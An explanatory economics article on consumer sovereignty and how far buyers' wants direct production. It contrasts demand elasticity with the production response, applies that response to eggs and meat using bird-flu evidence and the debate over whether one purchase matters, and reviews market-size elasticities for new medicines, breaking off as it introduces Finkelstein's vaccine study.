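# Consumer sovereignty and demand elasticity: measuring how far people's preferences direct production

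## What consumer sovereignty claims and what an elasticity measures

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that the wants of the people who buy and use goods decide what an economy makes. Economists use the phrase both as a description, meaning that producers in a market follow what consumers want, and as an ideal, meaning that an economy does well to the extent that it satisfies those wants. Adam Smith expressed the ideal in 1776 when he wrote that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production". Economists usually trace the name to William Harold Hutt's book *Economists and the Public* (1936).

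An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, as the percentage change in the first that follows a one per cent change in the second. The best known is the price elasticity of demand, which describes how buyers react to prices. In one limited sense, a large price elasticity is evidence that consumers are in charge, but it does not answer Hutt's question.

### Hutt's definition and his reason for it

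Hutt's definition is more political than the modern phrase suggests. He wrote that the consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he has not handed over to political institutions the power he can exercise socially through "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". Desmarais-Tremblay (2020), in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, interprets this as an economic version of John Stuart Mill's sovereignty of the individual. The term baffled some of Hutt's contemporaries, including the reviewer for *The Economic Journal*, who admitted that he could not understand it.

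Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt, in arguing that buyers should have this power, paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency and cared mostly about the exercise of power in a free society. A ministry, a cartel or a trade union can use its hold on resources to give orders, but buyers' power is divided into millions of small pieces, and no single buyer can order a factory to do anything. Competition then leads to "an impersonal control of the distribution of all productive resources", in Hutt's words, quoted by Magness, Carden and Murtazashvili in *Consumer Sovereignty and W. H. Hutt's Critique of the Colour Bar*. Because no particular person is in control, Hutt expected people to resent this control less than they would resent a ruler. He hoped that spreading power this thinly would bring liberty, tolerance and social peace.

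Hutt did not think that the markets of his day had achieved consumer sovereignty. Fellner and Spash, who are hostile to the concept, point out in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (2014) that he wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes as preconditions. These matter because buying only partly resembles voting. Even the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who favoured the comparison, granted in *Planned Chaos* that richer people cast more ballots, so any influence consumers have is weighted by what they can spend.

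Hutt's book also argues that economists can measure the achievements of the productive system only by "the extent to which they represent a response to consumers' will" (reprinted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*). This sentence matters more for measurement than the definition does, because a response has a size, at least in principle.

### Three claims that usually travel together

In ordinary use, "consumer sovereignty" combines three claims: that consumers direct production, that they are the best judges of their own welfare, and that they may choose freely among the goods on sale. Defenders of free markets tend to hold all three, so the claims can look like a single idea. *Consumer Sovereignty* (1968), an encyclopedia article by the American economist Jerome Rothenberg, divides the idea slightly differently. It separates consumer sovereignty from freedom of choice and from Pareto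 optimality (the rule that a change counts as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses), and it treats "consumers know their own wants best" as a premise of the free-market version. Its examples also apply to the three claims here.

Production can follow people's wants even if nobody chooses anything in a shop. A central authority could find out what people want through questionnaires, votes or psychological tests, and allocate resources accordingly. Norkus (2003), in *Consumer Sovereignty*, imagines a community that voluntarily puts a caring guru in charge of surveying its members' wants and allocating resources to meet them. He adds that the arrangement would be very fragile, because it depends on the guru's good will and on the members' honesty about what they want. Hutt himself made a similar allowance during the Second World War. He assumed that consumers wanted above all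 to win, so he reasoned that central planning for that purpose did not violate their sovereignty.

Consumers can also have free choice without influencing what is produced. An authority may set the economy's goals alone, produce to meet them, and let shoppers buy the resulting goods at market-clearing prices. Norkus, writing in Lithuania, says this description fits the Soviet-type economy. People may also judge their own welfare very well while having neither choice nor influence. For example, the inhabitants of a besieged town who all receive the same ration know better than the garrison commander what they lack.

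Consumers may also direct production and choose freely but judge badly. Hutt thought this was normal. He held that other people mould our tastes and deplored the "appalling taste of today", but he still wanted production to follow consumers' choices. He defended consumer sovereignty on grounds of tolerance, without assuming that buyers are wise. Rothenberg gives reasons why they might not be. Some purchases, such as a house or a dangerous operation, are rare, complicated and hard to undo, and a buyer may rationally not learn enough to choose well. An addict may know that the thing he wants most conflicts with nearly everything else he wants.

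There is some direct evidence on whether consumers judge best. Waldfogel (2005), in *Does consumer irrationality trump consumer sovereignty?*, found that people got 10 to 18 per cent more value per dollar from things they bought for themselves than from things they received from friends and relatives. But consumers valued both kinds of item themselves, so the comparison cannot show whether they are right about what is good for them.

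Rothenberg still thinks the claims are connected. Where markets respond to buyers, he thinks, free choice delivers consumer sovereignty "to a first approximation", and finding out what people want by other means costs much more. Norkus agrees, and insists that the connection is empirical, not logical. An economy could therefore have well-stocked shops and shoppers who are free to choose, yet their wants could have little effect on output. Only evidence can show whether a given economy is like that.

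Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist like Hutt, objected to the word "sovereignty". He argued in the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* that sovereignty is ultimate political power and rests on force, whereas consumers cannot force anybody to make anything. In his view, every seller is sovereign over his own labour and property, and obeys buyers only as far as he wants their money. A worker has the right to take a lower-paid job because she enjoys it, even if consumers would pay her more to do something else.

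Hutt's answer to this was that a producer who keeps back his time or land for his own enjoyment is himself consuming it, so consumers are still sovereign. Rothbard replied that on this definition consumers' sovereignty always holds, which makes it useless for analysing a market. He seems right, because a claim that no possible behaviour could contradict is not worth measuring. The version worth testing concerns goods that people make for sale. For those goods, Rothbard's point becomes a matter of degree, since the more producers care about things other than income, the less their output will follow what buyers want.

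### From wants to output, and back

The claim that consumers direct production is a claim about a causal chain. Preferences lead to purchases, which lead to production, and production may in turn affect preferences.

The step from preferences to purchases is often more complicated than it looks. Rothenberg's example is commercial television. A viewer may believe that he votes for a programme by watching it, but the sponsor who pays for the programme looks at sales of his product. A viewer who never buys the product therefore has almost no say in what is shown next, even if he watches every episode. Delegation is another complication. A patient leaves nearly every decision about treatment to the doctor, yet Rothenberg counts this as compatible with the patient's sovereignty, because the doctor's goal is the patient's best interests. An outside observer would see much the same purchases if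 the doctor had some other goal.

The boldest statement of how purchases direct production is in Mises's *Human Action*. He wrote that entrepreneurs are at the helm but the consumer is the captain, and that a businessman who disobeys suffers losses, goes bankrupt and is replaced by someone who obeys. This works only if buyers can go elsewhere and the firm has to bear its losses. It fails when a firm has no rivals, or when the state or a patient investor will cover its losses.

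Consumer sovereignty is harder to defend if the economy itself produces people's tastes, through advertising, habit or simply what is on sale. Economists call such tastes endogenous preferences. Rothenberg compares a consumer's choice to an arrow and the underlying want to its target. Information helps the arrow reach the target, whereas persuasion moves the target. If persuasion is strong and common, he writes, there is little reason to organise production around satisfying wants precisely, since it might be cheaper to make whatever is easy to make and then persuade people to want it. John Kenneth Galbraith had claimed in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that large corporations do roughly this, and called it the revised sequence.

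### What it means for wants to influence output

What people want or buy can match what firms produce for many reasons, so a match is not by itself evidence that consumers direct production. A firm may plan a new drink, advertise it, and sell it in large quantities to people who now want it. Their wants match the output, but the firm's plan caused both. Purchases match production even more reliably than wants do, because people can only buy what has been made. If frost kills half the coffee trees in Brazil, growers produce less coffee and people buy less, even though their taste for coffee hasn't changed.

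Influence, in the sense that matters here, is what happens under an intervention. Change what people want, hold the other causes of output fixed, and see how far output changes. In symbols, let output Q depend on wants w and on all the other causes z, such as weather, technology and taxes. The influence of a change in wants from w to w′ is then

Q(w′, z) − Q(w, z).

Suppose coffee drinkers lose some of their taste for coffee and would buy 100 tonnes less a month at the old price. If growers then produce 60 tonnes less a month, consumers' influence on coffee output, which this report calls the production response, is 60/100, or 0.6. If growers don't change their output, it is zero. Calculating the production response for a real food takes a formula that combines the behaviour of buyers and sellers. Farm economists use this formula for eggs and meat.

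The price has to be free to change, because growers usually find out that people want less coffee when its price falls. Holding it fixed would remove the connection being measured. The change in wants must also have a cause other than the producers. Otherwise a successful advertising campaign would count as consumers influencing the firm.

Researchers cannot directly change how much people like coffee, so they look for events that have a similar effect, such as a health scare or an ageing population that needs more heart medicine. How far to trust an estimate depends on how closely the event resembles a change in preferences.

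### The two price elasticities

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by one per cent. It is normally negative. Suppose a town's bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day at $4.00. If the price rises by 10 per cent, to $4.40, and sales drop by 5 per cent, to 950, the elasticity is −5 divided by 10, or −0.5. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and in that range a higher price increases revenue, here from $4,000 to $4,180 a day. If sales had dropped to 800 instead, the elasticity would have been −2 and revenue would have fallen to $3,520.

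The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity that producers offer when the price rises by one per cent. If the same 10 per cent rise leads the bakers to offer 1,030 loaves instead of 1,000, their supply elasticity is 0.3. With a year to buy ovens, they might offer 1,200, for an elasticity of 2. Supply nearly always responds more over a long period than a short one, so a supply elasticity means little without a time span.

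Demand elasticity measures how much purchases respond to price, whereas consumers' influence on production is how much output responds to what they want. In a hypothetical example, two towns each bake 1,000 loaves a day and sell them at $4.00, and shoppers in both have the same demand for bread, with an elasticity of −2. In the first town, a ministry fixes output at 1,000 loaves. In the second, competing bakers can bake more or fewer loaves at the same cost per loaf. People in both towns then come to want less bread, so that at $4.00 they would buy 100 fewer loaves. The first town still bakes 1,000 loaves, and the price has to fall to about $3.80 for them all to sell. The second town bakes 900. Consumers have no influence on output in the first town and complete influence in the second, although the demand elasticity is −2 in both.

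A small demand elasticity also doesn't prove that consumers have little influence over production. People buy about as much table salt when its price rises, because it costs so little and has no good substitute. If they stopped wanting salt on their food, salt makers would still have to cut production. A demand elasticity describes how buyers move along a demand curve as the price changes while their tastes stay the same, whereas a change in tastes moves the curve.

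### What a demand elasticity does show

What buyers' reaction to prices does reveal is their power to leave. Abba Lerner, one of the London School of Economics circle to which Hutt's friends belonged, published the standard formula in 1934. For a firm that sets its own price so as to earn the most profit,

(P − MC) / P = 1 / |ε|

where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and |ε| is the price elasticity of demand for that firm's product, without its minus sign. The left-hand side is the share of the price that the firm keeps above the cost of the last unit.

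If the firm raises its price by one per cent, it gains about one per cent of its revenue from the customers who stay, but it loses |ε| per cent of its sales and the margin on each of them. If the gain were larger than the loss, the firm would raise its price further, and if it were smaller, the firm would lower it. The two are therefore equal at the most profitable price, so the margin as a share of the price, multiplied by |ε|, equals one.

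If a product has a marginal cost of $10 and its demand elasticity is −2, the firm's profit-maximizing margin is 1/2 of the price, so it charges $20. With 1,000 customers who each buy one unit, raising the price by 20 cents would bring in about $200, but 20 customers would leave, and the firm would lose its $10 margin on each, for a loss of $200. With an elasticity of −5, the margin is only 1/5 of the price, and the firm charges $12.50. Buyers who leave more readily pay $7.50 less, although the firm's costs are the same and it is still maximizing profit.

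The elasticity in the formula is that of one firm's product, not of the whole market. Drivers as a group cut back rather little when petrol prices rise, but a filling station that raised its price alone would lose most of its customers. The formula also has no sensible solution when |ε| is below 1, because a lone seller facing inelastic demand would earn more from every further price rise and would keep raising the price until enough buyers began to leave. A high elasticity is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that buyers have good alternatives at a price close to cost, or that a monopolist has already raised the price to the point where even poor alternatives start to look attractive. Competition lawyers call confusing these two situations the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about DuPont.

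Hutt argued that producers violate consumers' sovereignty when they hold back output to raise the price. Rothbard replied that this benefits producers only where demand is inelastic, and that demand is inelastic only because consumers choose to keep buying. If they objected, they could boycott the seller and make their demand elastic. He concluded that consumers who don't do so are satisfied.

A shopper can sensibly dislike the price of bread and keep paying it. If she alone stops buying, she goes without bread and the price does not noticeably change. A boycott would help her only if thousands of others joined, and she cannot make them. Her purchases show that she would rather have bread at that price than go without, but not that she is content with how the bakers run their trade.

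Consumers' ability to switch away from a product gives them influence over what is already on sale. A shopper who can switch among five brands of white bread has a strong influence on its price. But if she would rather have rye and no baker sells it, measuring her elasticity for each of the five brands will not reveal that preference.

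## Eggs and meat: how much production falls when buyers stop buying

When buyers want one fewer egg, farmers usually cut output by somewhat less than one egg. The formula for this response uses only the price elasticities of supply and demand. Farm economists use it, and so do animal-welfare groups, which want to know how many fewer hens or pigs farmers raise when somebody gives up eggs or pork.

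### From two elasticities to one number

Suppose the farms around a city sell 100,000 dozen eggs a day at $3.00 a dozen, and some of their customers stop wanting eggs. At $3.00, people now buy 1,000 dozen fewer a day. The farms can't sell all their eggs at that price, so the price falls. As it falls, farmers produce less, because some eggs now cost more to produce than they sell for, and people who still like eggs buy a few more. The price stops falling when the drop in production and the extra purchases add up to 1,000 dozen a day.

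Let D be the drop in what buyers want at the old price, x the drop in production, Q the original output and p the proportion by which the price falls. Write Es for the supply elasticity and Ed for the demand elasticity, which is negative. Farmers cut output along their supply curve, so

x = Es × p × Q.

Sales also fall by x, which is the original drop in what buyers wanted minus what the lower price wins back:

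x = D + Ed × p × Q.

(The last term is negative because Ed is.) The first equation means that p × Q equals x/Es. Putting that into the second and collecting the terms in x gives the production response:

x / D = Es / (Es − Ed).

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, production falls by 0.8 eggs (2/2.5) for every egg that buyers give up. In the example, the price falls by 0.4 per cent, a little over a cent. Farmers produce 800 dozen fewer eggs (0.8 per cent), and the remaining egg-eaters buy 200 dozen more (0.2 per cent), a fifth of what the first group gave up.

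If supply is completely fixed, as in the town whose ministry set the number of loaves, Es is zero and output doesn't fall. Instead, the price falls by 2 per cent, to $2.94, and other buyers take all 1,000 dozen. If supply is perfectly elastic, as with the competing bakers, whose cost per loaf never changed, the price stays the same and output falls by the full 1,000 dozen. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* gives a geometric version of this argument. It treats both curves as straight lines near the point where they cross, so the result is exact only for very small shifts. The formula also assumes that sellers take the market price as given, which is truer of egg farmers than of a firm that sets its own price.

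Elastic demand protects shoppers against a seller who wants to overcharge them, but it also makes output respond less to changes in their tastes. If demand in the example were four times as elastic, at −2, the response would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Buyers who readily cut back when the price rises also readily buy more when it falls, so they take up more of what others give up.

### Estimates for six foods

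The best-known estimates are in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), by the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk. The figures below come from a draft of the book, as reproduced in Brian Tomasik's *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009). The last column is calculated from those figures and shows how many times larger than the demand elasticity the supply elasticity must be for the formula to give each response.

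| If people give up one unit of | Production falls by | Implied supply elasticity ÷ demand elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 0.91 | 10 |
| Chicken | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Pork | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| Veal | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Beef | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Milk | 0.56 | 1.3 |

Norwood and Lusk obtained these numbers by combining estimates of supply and demand elasticities, some from their own studies of demand. According to Tomasik, they judged supply to be inelastic for beef and, to a lesser extent, milk, and fairly elastic for pork and probably for chicken and eggs. Much of that ordering comes from how quickly the animals reproduce and grow. A cow carries a calf for most of a year, and the calf needs many more months to reach slaughter weight, whereas a broiler chicken lives about six weeks.

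These figures are more than fifteen years old, and they probably understate the long-run response. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman argue that over six months to a year or more, the response for chicken should be close to one. They reason that competition keeps profits so thin that some farmers are always close to leaving the business. When the price drops, most growers absorb the loss, but those farmers give up a contract or sell their land. Farmers keep leaving until the price is back at the cost of the least profitable grower still in business. That cost doesn't depend much on how many people like chicken, so the price returns to roughly where it began, and other people have no reason to eat more chicken. The forum essay *How much does consumption affect production?* also starts from a strong presumption of one for one in the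 long run, and its author doubts that adding short-run elasticities improves the estimate.

The argument is persuasive for chicken, because a company can cancel a grower's contract within a year and the grower's land and labour have other uses. It is weaker for beef. The philosopher Mark Budolfson points out that American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government buy all the scarce permits and graze the maximum number of cattle on them, whatever the price of beef. The feed market also keeps the response below one for every kind of meat, because feed gets cheaper when farmers raise fewer animals, which slows the reduction. McMullen and Halteman concede that long-run supply is hard to measure and that they have no accurate studies of particular industries to cite. Their figure of "close to one" comes from the theory of competitive markets, not from direct measurement.

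Both of them also accept that a government can keep farmers producing while demand falls, by guaranteeing a price and buying what shoppers leave. McMullen and Halteman say that American farm policy has largely dropped such schemes, and that even under them production did respond to demand, but late.

### Finding the two curves

The formula's accuracy depends on its elasticities, which are hard to estimate from market records because supply and tastes can change at the same time. Suppose people buy 100 tonnes of eggs at $3,000 a tonne one year and 100 tonnes at $3,600 the next. Disease may have reduced the flocks in the same year that a high-protein diet became fashionable. With the old tastes, people might have bought only 90 tonnes at $3,600, so the records would wrongly suggest that price doesn't affect how much people buy.

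In 1927 the American economist Elmer Working explained why price and quantity data alone may not reveal a demand curve. Each year's price and quantity is the point where that year's supply and demand curves cross. If only supply has moved, the points lie along the demand curve. If only demand has moved, they lie along the supply curve. If both have moved, a line drawn through the points is neither curve, and more years of the same data don't help. This problem affected a US Department of Agriculture study of the American egg market, which used figures for 1931 to 1954 without the war years. The department's economists estimated the equations once by ordinary least squares, which fits each equation separately, and once by a method that allows for supply and demand acting together. The estimates from the two methods differed more for demand than for supply.

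Philip Wright published a way out in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. He looked for something that moves one curve and leaves the other alone, which economists now call an instrumental variable. To find the demand elasticity, a researcher needs an event that changes how much farmers can supply and affects buyers only through the price. Then

Ed = (percentage change in quantity due to the event) / (percentage change in price due to the event).

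Bird flu is close to an ideal event of this kind. Since 2022 it has affected 127 million egg-laying hens in the United States, according to Farm Bureau figures reported in Shipp's *Part 2* (2025). The virus kills hens regardless of how much people want eggs, and farms need months to replace a flock. When hens die, the supply curve shifts left, and the price rises until people cut back enough to match the smaller number of eggs.

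Only very large price increases made Americans cut back on eggs. Ag Data News' *Americans Really Like Eggs* describes a year in which the number of laying hens fell by 4 per cent and the price rose by 228 per cent. Dividing the first change by the second gives a demand elasticity of about −0.02. Over the thirteen Januaries from 2013, a 1 per cent drop in quantity went with an average price rise of 17 per cent, an elasticity of −0.06. USDA Economic Research Service's *Egg price impacts of the 2014-15 highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak* covers an earlier outbreak, when egg production from May to December 2015 was 10 per cent below the previous year's and the benchmark New York price was 61 per cent higher, giving a larger elasticity of −0.16.

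None of these applies Wright's method cleanly, as Ag Data News acknowledges. Some of the yearly changes in its thirteen Januaries may reflect changes in taste, in which case the fitted line mixes the supply and demand curves and true demand is more elastic than −0.06. The suggested remedy is to use monthly data, with outbreaks as the instrument. Even that estimate could be biased if bird flu affected buyers directly. Demand would look more elastic than it is if the news frightened people into buying fewer eggs at any given price, and less elastic if it made them hoard.

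Some bird-flu figures for egg demand are calculated from an assumed elasticity, so they aren't evidence of how buyers responded. *2024 HPAI Impacts Egg Prices* (2025), a University of Arkansas analysis, reports that egg prices rose 9 per cent in 2024 and quantity fell 2 per cent, but the analysts calculated the 2 per cent by multiplying the price rise by an elasticity of −0.228 from earlier studies. This was a reasonable way to estimate what the shortage cost consumers, which came to $1.41 billion, but it can't confirm the elasticity. Early in the outbreak, Lusk worked from quantity to price in *Price impacts of avian influenza (bird flu)*. With about 4 million of 300 million hens dead and an elasticity of −0.15, he predicted that prices would rise by 8.7 per cent. Later prices could have tested that forecast, but the flu kept spreading. In *Egg prices and avian influenza*, Lusk later counted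 about 44.5 million affected hens, with prices up roughly 60 per cent over the year. Those two figures don't give a new elasticity, because farms had been restocking in the meantime.

The estimates of egg demand elasticity therefore run from about −0.02 to −0.23. This spread matters less the longer farmers have to adjust. If the supply elasticity is 2, which is plausible once farmers have had years to build or close henhouses, these estimates give a production response between 0.90 and 0.99. If farmers have only a few months and the supply elasticity is 0.2, the range widens to between 0.47 and 0.91. Norwood and Lusk's 0.91 for eggs is what the formula gives for a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of −0.2.

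Eggs thus resemble table salt: demand for them is very inelastic, yet they have the highest production response of the six foods.

Researchers can use bird flu to measure only the buyers' half of the formula. To measure how farmers respond, they need an event that changes demand without affecting the hens. The pandemic of 2020 came close for chicken, when restaurants closed and stopped ordering. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes a *New York Times* report from that year describing one processor that smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs every week. This is good evidence that production quickly follows demand, but it doesn't supply an elasticity, and the shock was far larger than any that a group of shoppers is likely to cause by changing its diet.

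### Whether one purchase can matter

Some philosophers agree that production falls when millions of people stop buying chicken, but deny that one person's choice has any effect. A shop orders chickens by the case and a farm raises them by the shed, so if one customer stops buying, the shop will probably order the same number as before. The usual reply comes from Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan. Kagan reasons that there must be some number T such that every T-th purchase triggers an order for T more chickens. A shopper doesn't know T or whether her purchase will trigger an order, but she has a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens, so on average her purchase adds one.

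McMullen and Halteman give the example of a shop that orders chickens in batches of 50. Only one purchase in 50 triggers a new order, so the expected effect of a purchase is 1/50 × 50 = 1 bird. They also estimate the batch size for the American chicken industry, where an average grower raises 329,000 birds a year. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay a delivery to one grower by a day, the batch is about 900 birds, and a shopper has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by 900 birds.

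Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, shows that this arithmetic can fail. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. On Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should cause about one more to be printed. But sales never come near 18,000, so the chance that one purchase pushes them past that threshold is practically zero, and so is its expected effect on production. Budolfson thinks meat is similar because every stage between farm and shop reliably has some slack, such as meat that passes its date and becomes dog food, and this slack absorbs one customer's decision.

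Budolfson is right that the expected effect is the probability of being at a threshold multiplied by the size of the batch, and that nothing guarantees that the probability is 1/T. Isaacs and colleagues grant him this point, though they disagree with his conclusion. The remaining factual question is how much a shopper knows about her distance from the next threshold. In Richard's case she knows that it is far away. In a supermarket she normally has no idea, and she can't work it out from waste on the shelves. McMullen and Halteman distinguish stock that a shop must run down before it reorders, which acts as a threshold, from waste that is always there. Constant waste is the same size whether demand is high or low, so it can't absorb a change in demand.

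The T-shirt case also relies on Budolfson's footnote that Richard's shirts disintegrate after a month, so nothing carries over to the next month. But supermarket tills record each sale, and the ordering system works from the running rate of sales. A purchase that doesn't trigger today's order still brings the next one slightly closer. Votes don't accumulate from one election to the next, which weakens Budolfson's comparison with voting in a safe seat.

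Isaacs and colleagues make an argument that doesn't require guessing at thresholds. A million extra chicken purchases, scattered across the United States over an ordinary week, would raise consumption by about half a per cent. At Norwood and Lusk's figure of 0.76, farmers would raise about 760,000 more chickens in response. That total is the sum of the effects of adding the purchases one at a time, so they can't all have an expected effect below 0.76. If 900,000 of them had no effect, the other 100,000 would have to add an average of 7.6 chickens each. Some purchases may have no effect, and an employee who knows her shop's ordering rule might be able to identify one for certain. But an ordinary shopper has no reason to think hers is one of them.

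This seems to settle the matter for most purchases of chicken, provided that the figure for a million purchases is sound. Budolfson also combines two objections, one about batches and one about prices, that are better treated separately. He argues that a one-cent change in the price of cattle won't lead a rancher to change the size of his herd. That may be true, but if no rancher responded to small price changes, a large change made up of many small ones would have little effect either. His objection about prices is therefore a claim that supply is inelastic, which should be accounted for in the supply elasticity, Es. Batches make the effect of one purchase uncertain but don't reduce it on average, while the price response does. With batches of 900 and a production response of 0.76, a shopper who gives up one chicken has about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing the production of 684.

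### Goods that nobody sells yet

The production response describes small changes in the quantity of an existing good, one market at a time. Someone who gives up eggs may buy tofu instead. According to McMullen and Halteman, as more people buy tofu, distribution can get cheaper, shops can stock more varieties, and restaurants can put it on their menus, which makes it easier for the next person to switch. The formula for eggs leaves out these effects, so the influence of a change in diet may be larger than 0.91 suggests.

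The 0.91 figure also doesn't cover how farmers produce eggs, because it measures only the number of eggs. A shopper who wants the same number of eggs from hens with more room hasn't changed the demand for eggs. Her preference affects production only if shops sell such eggs separately, in which case those eggs have their own demand curve and production response.

A product that nobody sells, like the rye bread the shopper wanted, has no elasticity to put into the formula. Wants can still bring it into existence by leading a company to pay for development before it has sold anything. McMullen and Halteman note that investors put money into plant-based meat only once the market looks large enough. That decision also has a threshold, but there are no past sales to estimate the odds of crossing it from. For new medicines, economists have measured how strongly such decisions respond to the number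 of potential buyers and their incomes.

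## New medicines: whether research follows the number and income of buyers

The most important decision about a medicine is whether to develop it, and measuring how production responds to demand misses that decision. Once a company has developed a pill, making more of them costs little, so the number produced follows demand closely. Development comes years earlier and is expensive. Around 2003, a common estimate of the cost of developing a drug, including failed attempts, was $800 million. A company will spend that much only if it expects enough people to spend enough money on the drug.

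Economists measure this kind of influence with the market-size elasticity, the percentage change in the number of new products when potential spending on that kind of product rises by one per cent:

η = (percentage change in new products) / (percentage change in potential spending).

If potential spending on asthma drugs rises by 10 per cent and companies bring out 22 new ones in a decade instead of 20, the elasticity η is 1. If they bring out 21, η is 0.5.

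Sales records alone can't supply this number, because high spending on a disease may be the result of good treatments rather than the reason companies developed them. As with eggs, researchers need a change in demand that the producers did not cause.

### Ageing as a source of demand

The economists Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of the American population to test whether drug research follows market size. The baby boomers were under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1980s and 1990s. As they aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people use, regardless of what chemists were discovering.

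Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. From a household survey of 1996 to 1998, they worked out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They multiplied these shares by the total income of each age group in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000 and added up the results:

M(c, t) = Σ u(c, a) × i(a, t), summed over age groups a.

M is the potential market for category c in period t, u is the share of income that age group a spends on the category, and i is that group's total income. Only i changes over time, so M stays the same if an effective heart drug leads fifty-year-olds to spend more on heart drugs.

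Suppose people under 30 earn $1,000 billion and spend 0.1 per cent of it on antibiotics and 0.01 per cent on heart drugs, while people aged 30 to 60 earn $2,000 billion and spend 0.02 per cent on antibiotics and 0.1 per cent on heart drugs. The potential market is then $1.4 billion for antibiotics and $2.1 billion for heart drugs. If the older group grows and its total income rises by 10 per cent, the antibiotic market grows by about 3 per cent and the heart drug market by nearly 10 per cent. If research follows the number and income of buyers, companies should then bring out more new heart drugs relative to antibiotics.

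When the potential market for drugs grew by 1 per cent, the number of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved rose by about 6 per cent. Many of these were generics, which are copies of existing drugs. Without generics the rise was about 4 per cent, and for drugs with an entirely new active ingredient it was between 4 and 6 per cent. Approvals of these new drugs responded most strongly to the size of the market five years ahead, which is plausible because companies can predict how the population will age.

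An elasticity of 4 seems too high, since it means that a 1 per cent larger potential market brings about 4 per cent more new drugs. Acemoglu and Linn explain it by the difference between potential and actual markets. In a survey of doctors, actual use of drugs in a category grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent growth in the potential market. New drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to the actual market, an elasticity of about 1, as their theory predicts. But they acknowledge that use per person may have grown partly because there were more and better drugs. In that case, measuring the market by actual use brings back the circularity that the ageing method removes.

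The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Acemoglu and Linn gave more weight to categories with more spending. Without those weights, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.8, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true value could easily be zero, although the estimate for new ingredients remains significant. Leaving out antibiotics or allowing each major class of drug its own time trend has a similar effect on the non-generic estimate and makes the estimate for new ingredients insignificant too. The time trends matter because ageing is also a smooth trend, and the method can hardly tell the two apart. Acemoglu and Linn also found no significant link between the size of the American market and pharmaceutical patents. Controlling for public research funding made little difference to the results.

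Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4 also describes how companies divide their research among diseases, since it comes from comparing categories in the same period. When they removed the controls for the period, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell to 0.22. They warn that the effect of the whole market on total research could be quite different from its effect on how companies divide that research.

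### A much lower estimate

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.23 in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, about a seventeenth of Acemoglu and Linn's figure. They had sales data for 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient (new chemical entities). They estimated what each drug would earn over its life, filling in the years outside the data from the usual sales pattern for drugs of its class. To avoid the circularity, they used only the part of the revenue they could predict from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income. The 0.23 is an average across disease classes, each with its own elasticity. Their preferred model with one elasticity for all classes gave 0.10, and their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 overall.

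Most of the gap arises because Dubois and colleagues measure the response to actual revenue, whereas Acemoglu and Linn's 4 is a response to potential spending. Converted to actual use, Acemoglu and Linn's figure is about 1, which reduces the difference from seventeenfold to fourfold. Period controls probably don't explain the rest. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate without them is 0.22, almost exactly Dubois and colleagues' figure, but Dubois and colleagues did control for the period, so the match is probably a coincidence.

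The remaining difference has more to do with competition and costs. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, each new drug takes the whole market until a better one replaces it, so twice the revenue pays for twice the research. Dubois and colleagues object that drugs for the same condition usually share the market, because they have different side effects and suit different patients, so each new rival lowers the others' profit margins. Companies may also use up the easiest ideas, or need larger trials to show that a new drug improves on the old ones. If revenue grows by 10 per cent and the number of drugs by 2.3 per cent, revenue per drug grows by about 7.5 per cent. High profits should have attracted more drugs, so Dubois and colleagues infer that the cost of bringing one out rises with the market. Their data also include countries that regulate drug prices, where margins may be lower than in the United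 States.

The two estimates are closer in dollars than they look. Dubois and colleagues calculate that one more new drug requires an extra $2.5 billion of revenue over the drug's life. Acemoglu and Linn's rough check is that a potential market larger by 2.5 per cent, or about $100 million a year in an average category, should bring one more non-generic drug. Over fifteen years that is about $1.5 billion, comfortably above the cost of development. But their elasticity applies to the number of drugs in each five-year period, so a market that stays larger should bring another extra drug every five years. The extra revenue per drug would then be only about $500 million, too little to cover development. If actual spending grows four times as fast as potential spending, the extra revenue is roughly $2 billion per drug, which would cover it.

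A market-size elasticity between 0.2 and 1, measured against actual spending, therefore seems reasonable. Dubois and colleagues review earlier estimates for new drugs, most of which are near 0.5.

### The stages that respond

Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three American policies that suddenly made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government began to protect the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the affected vaccines with vaccines against 26 other diseases.

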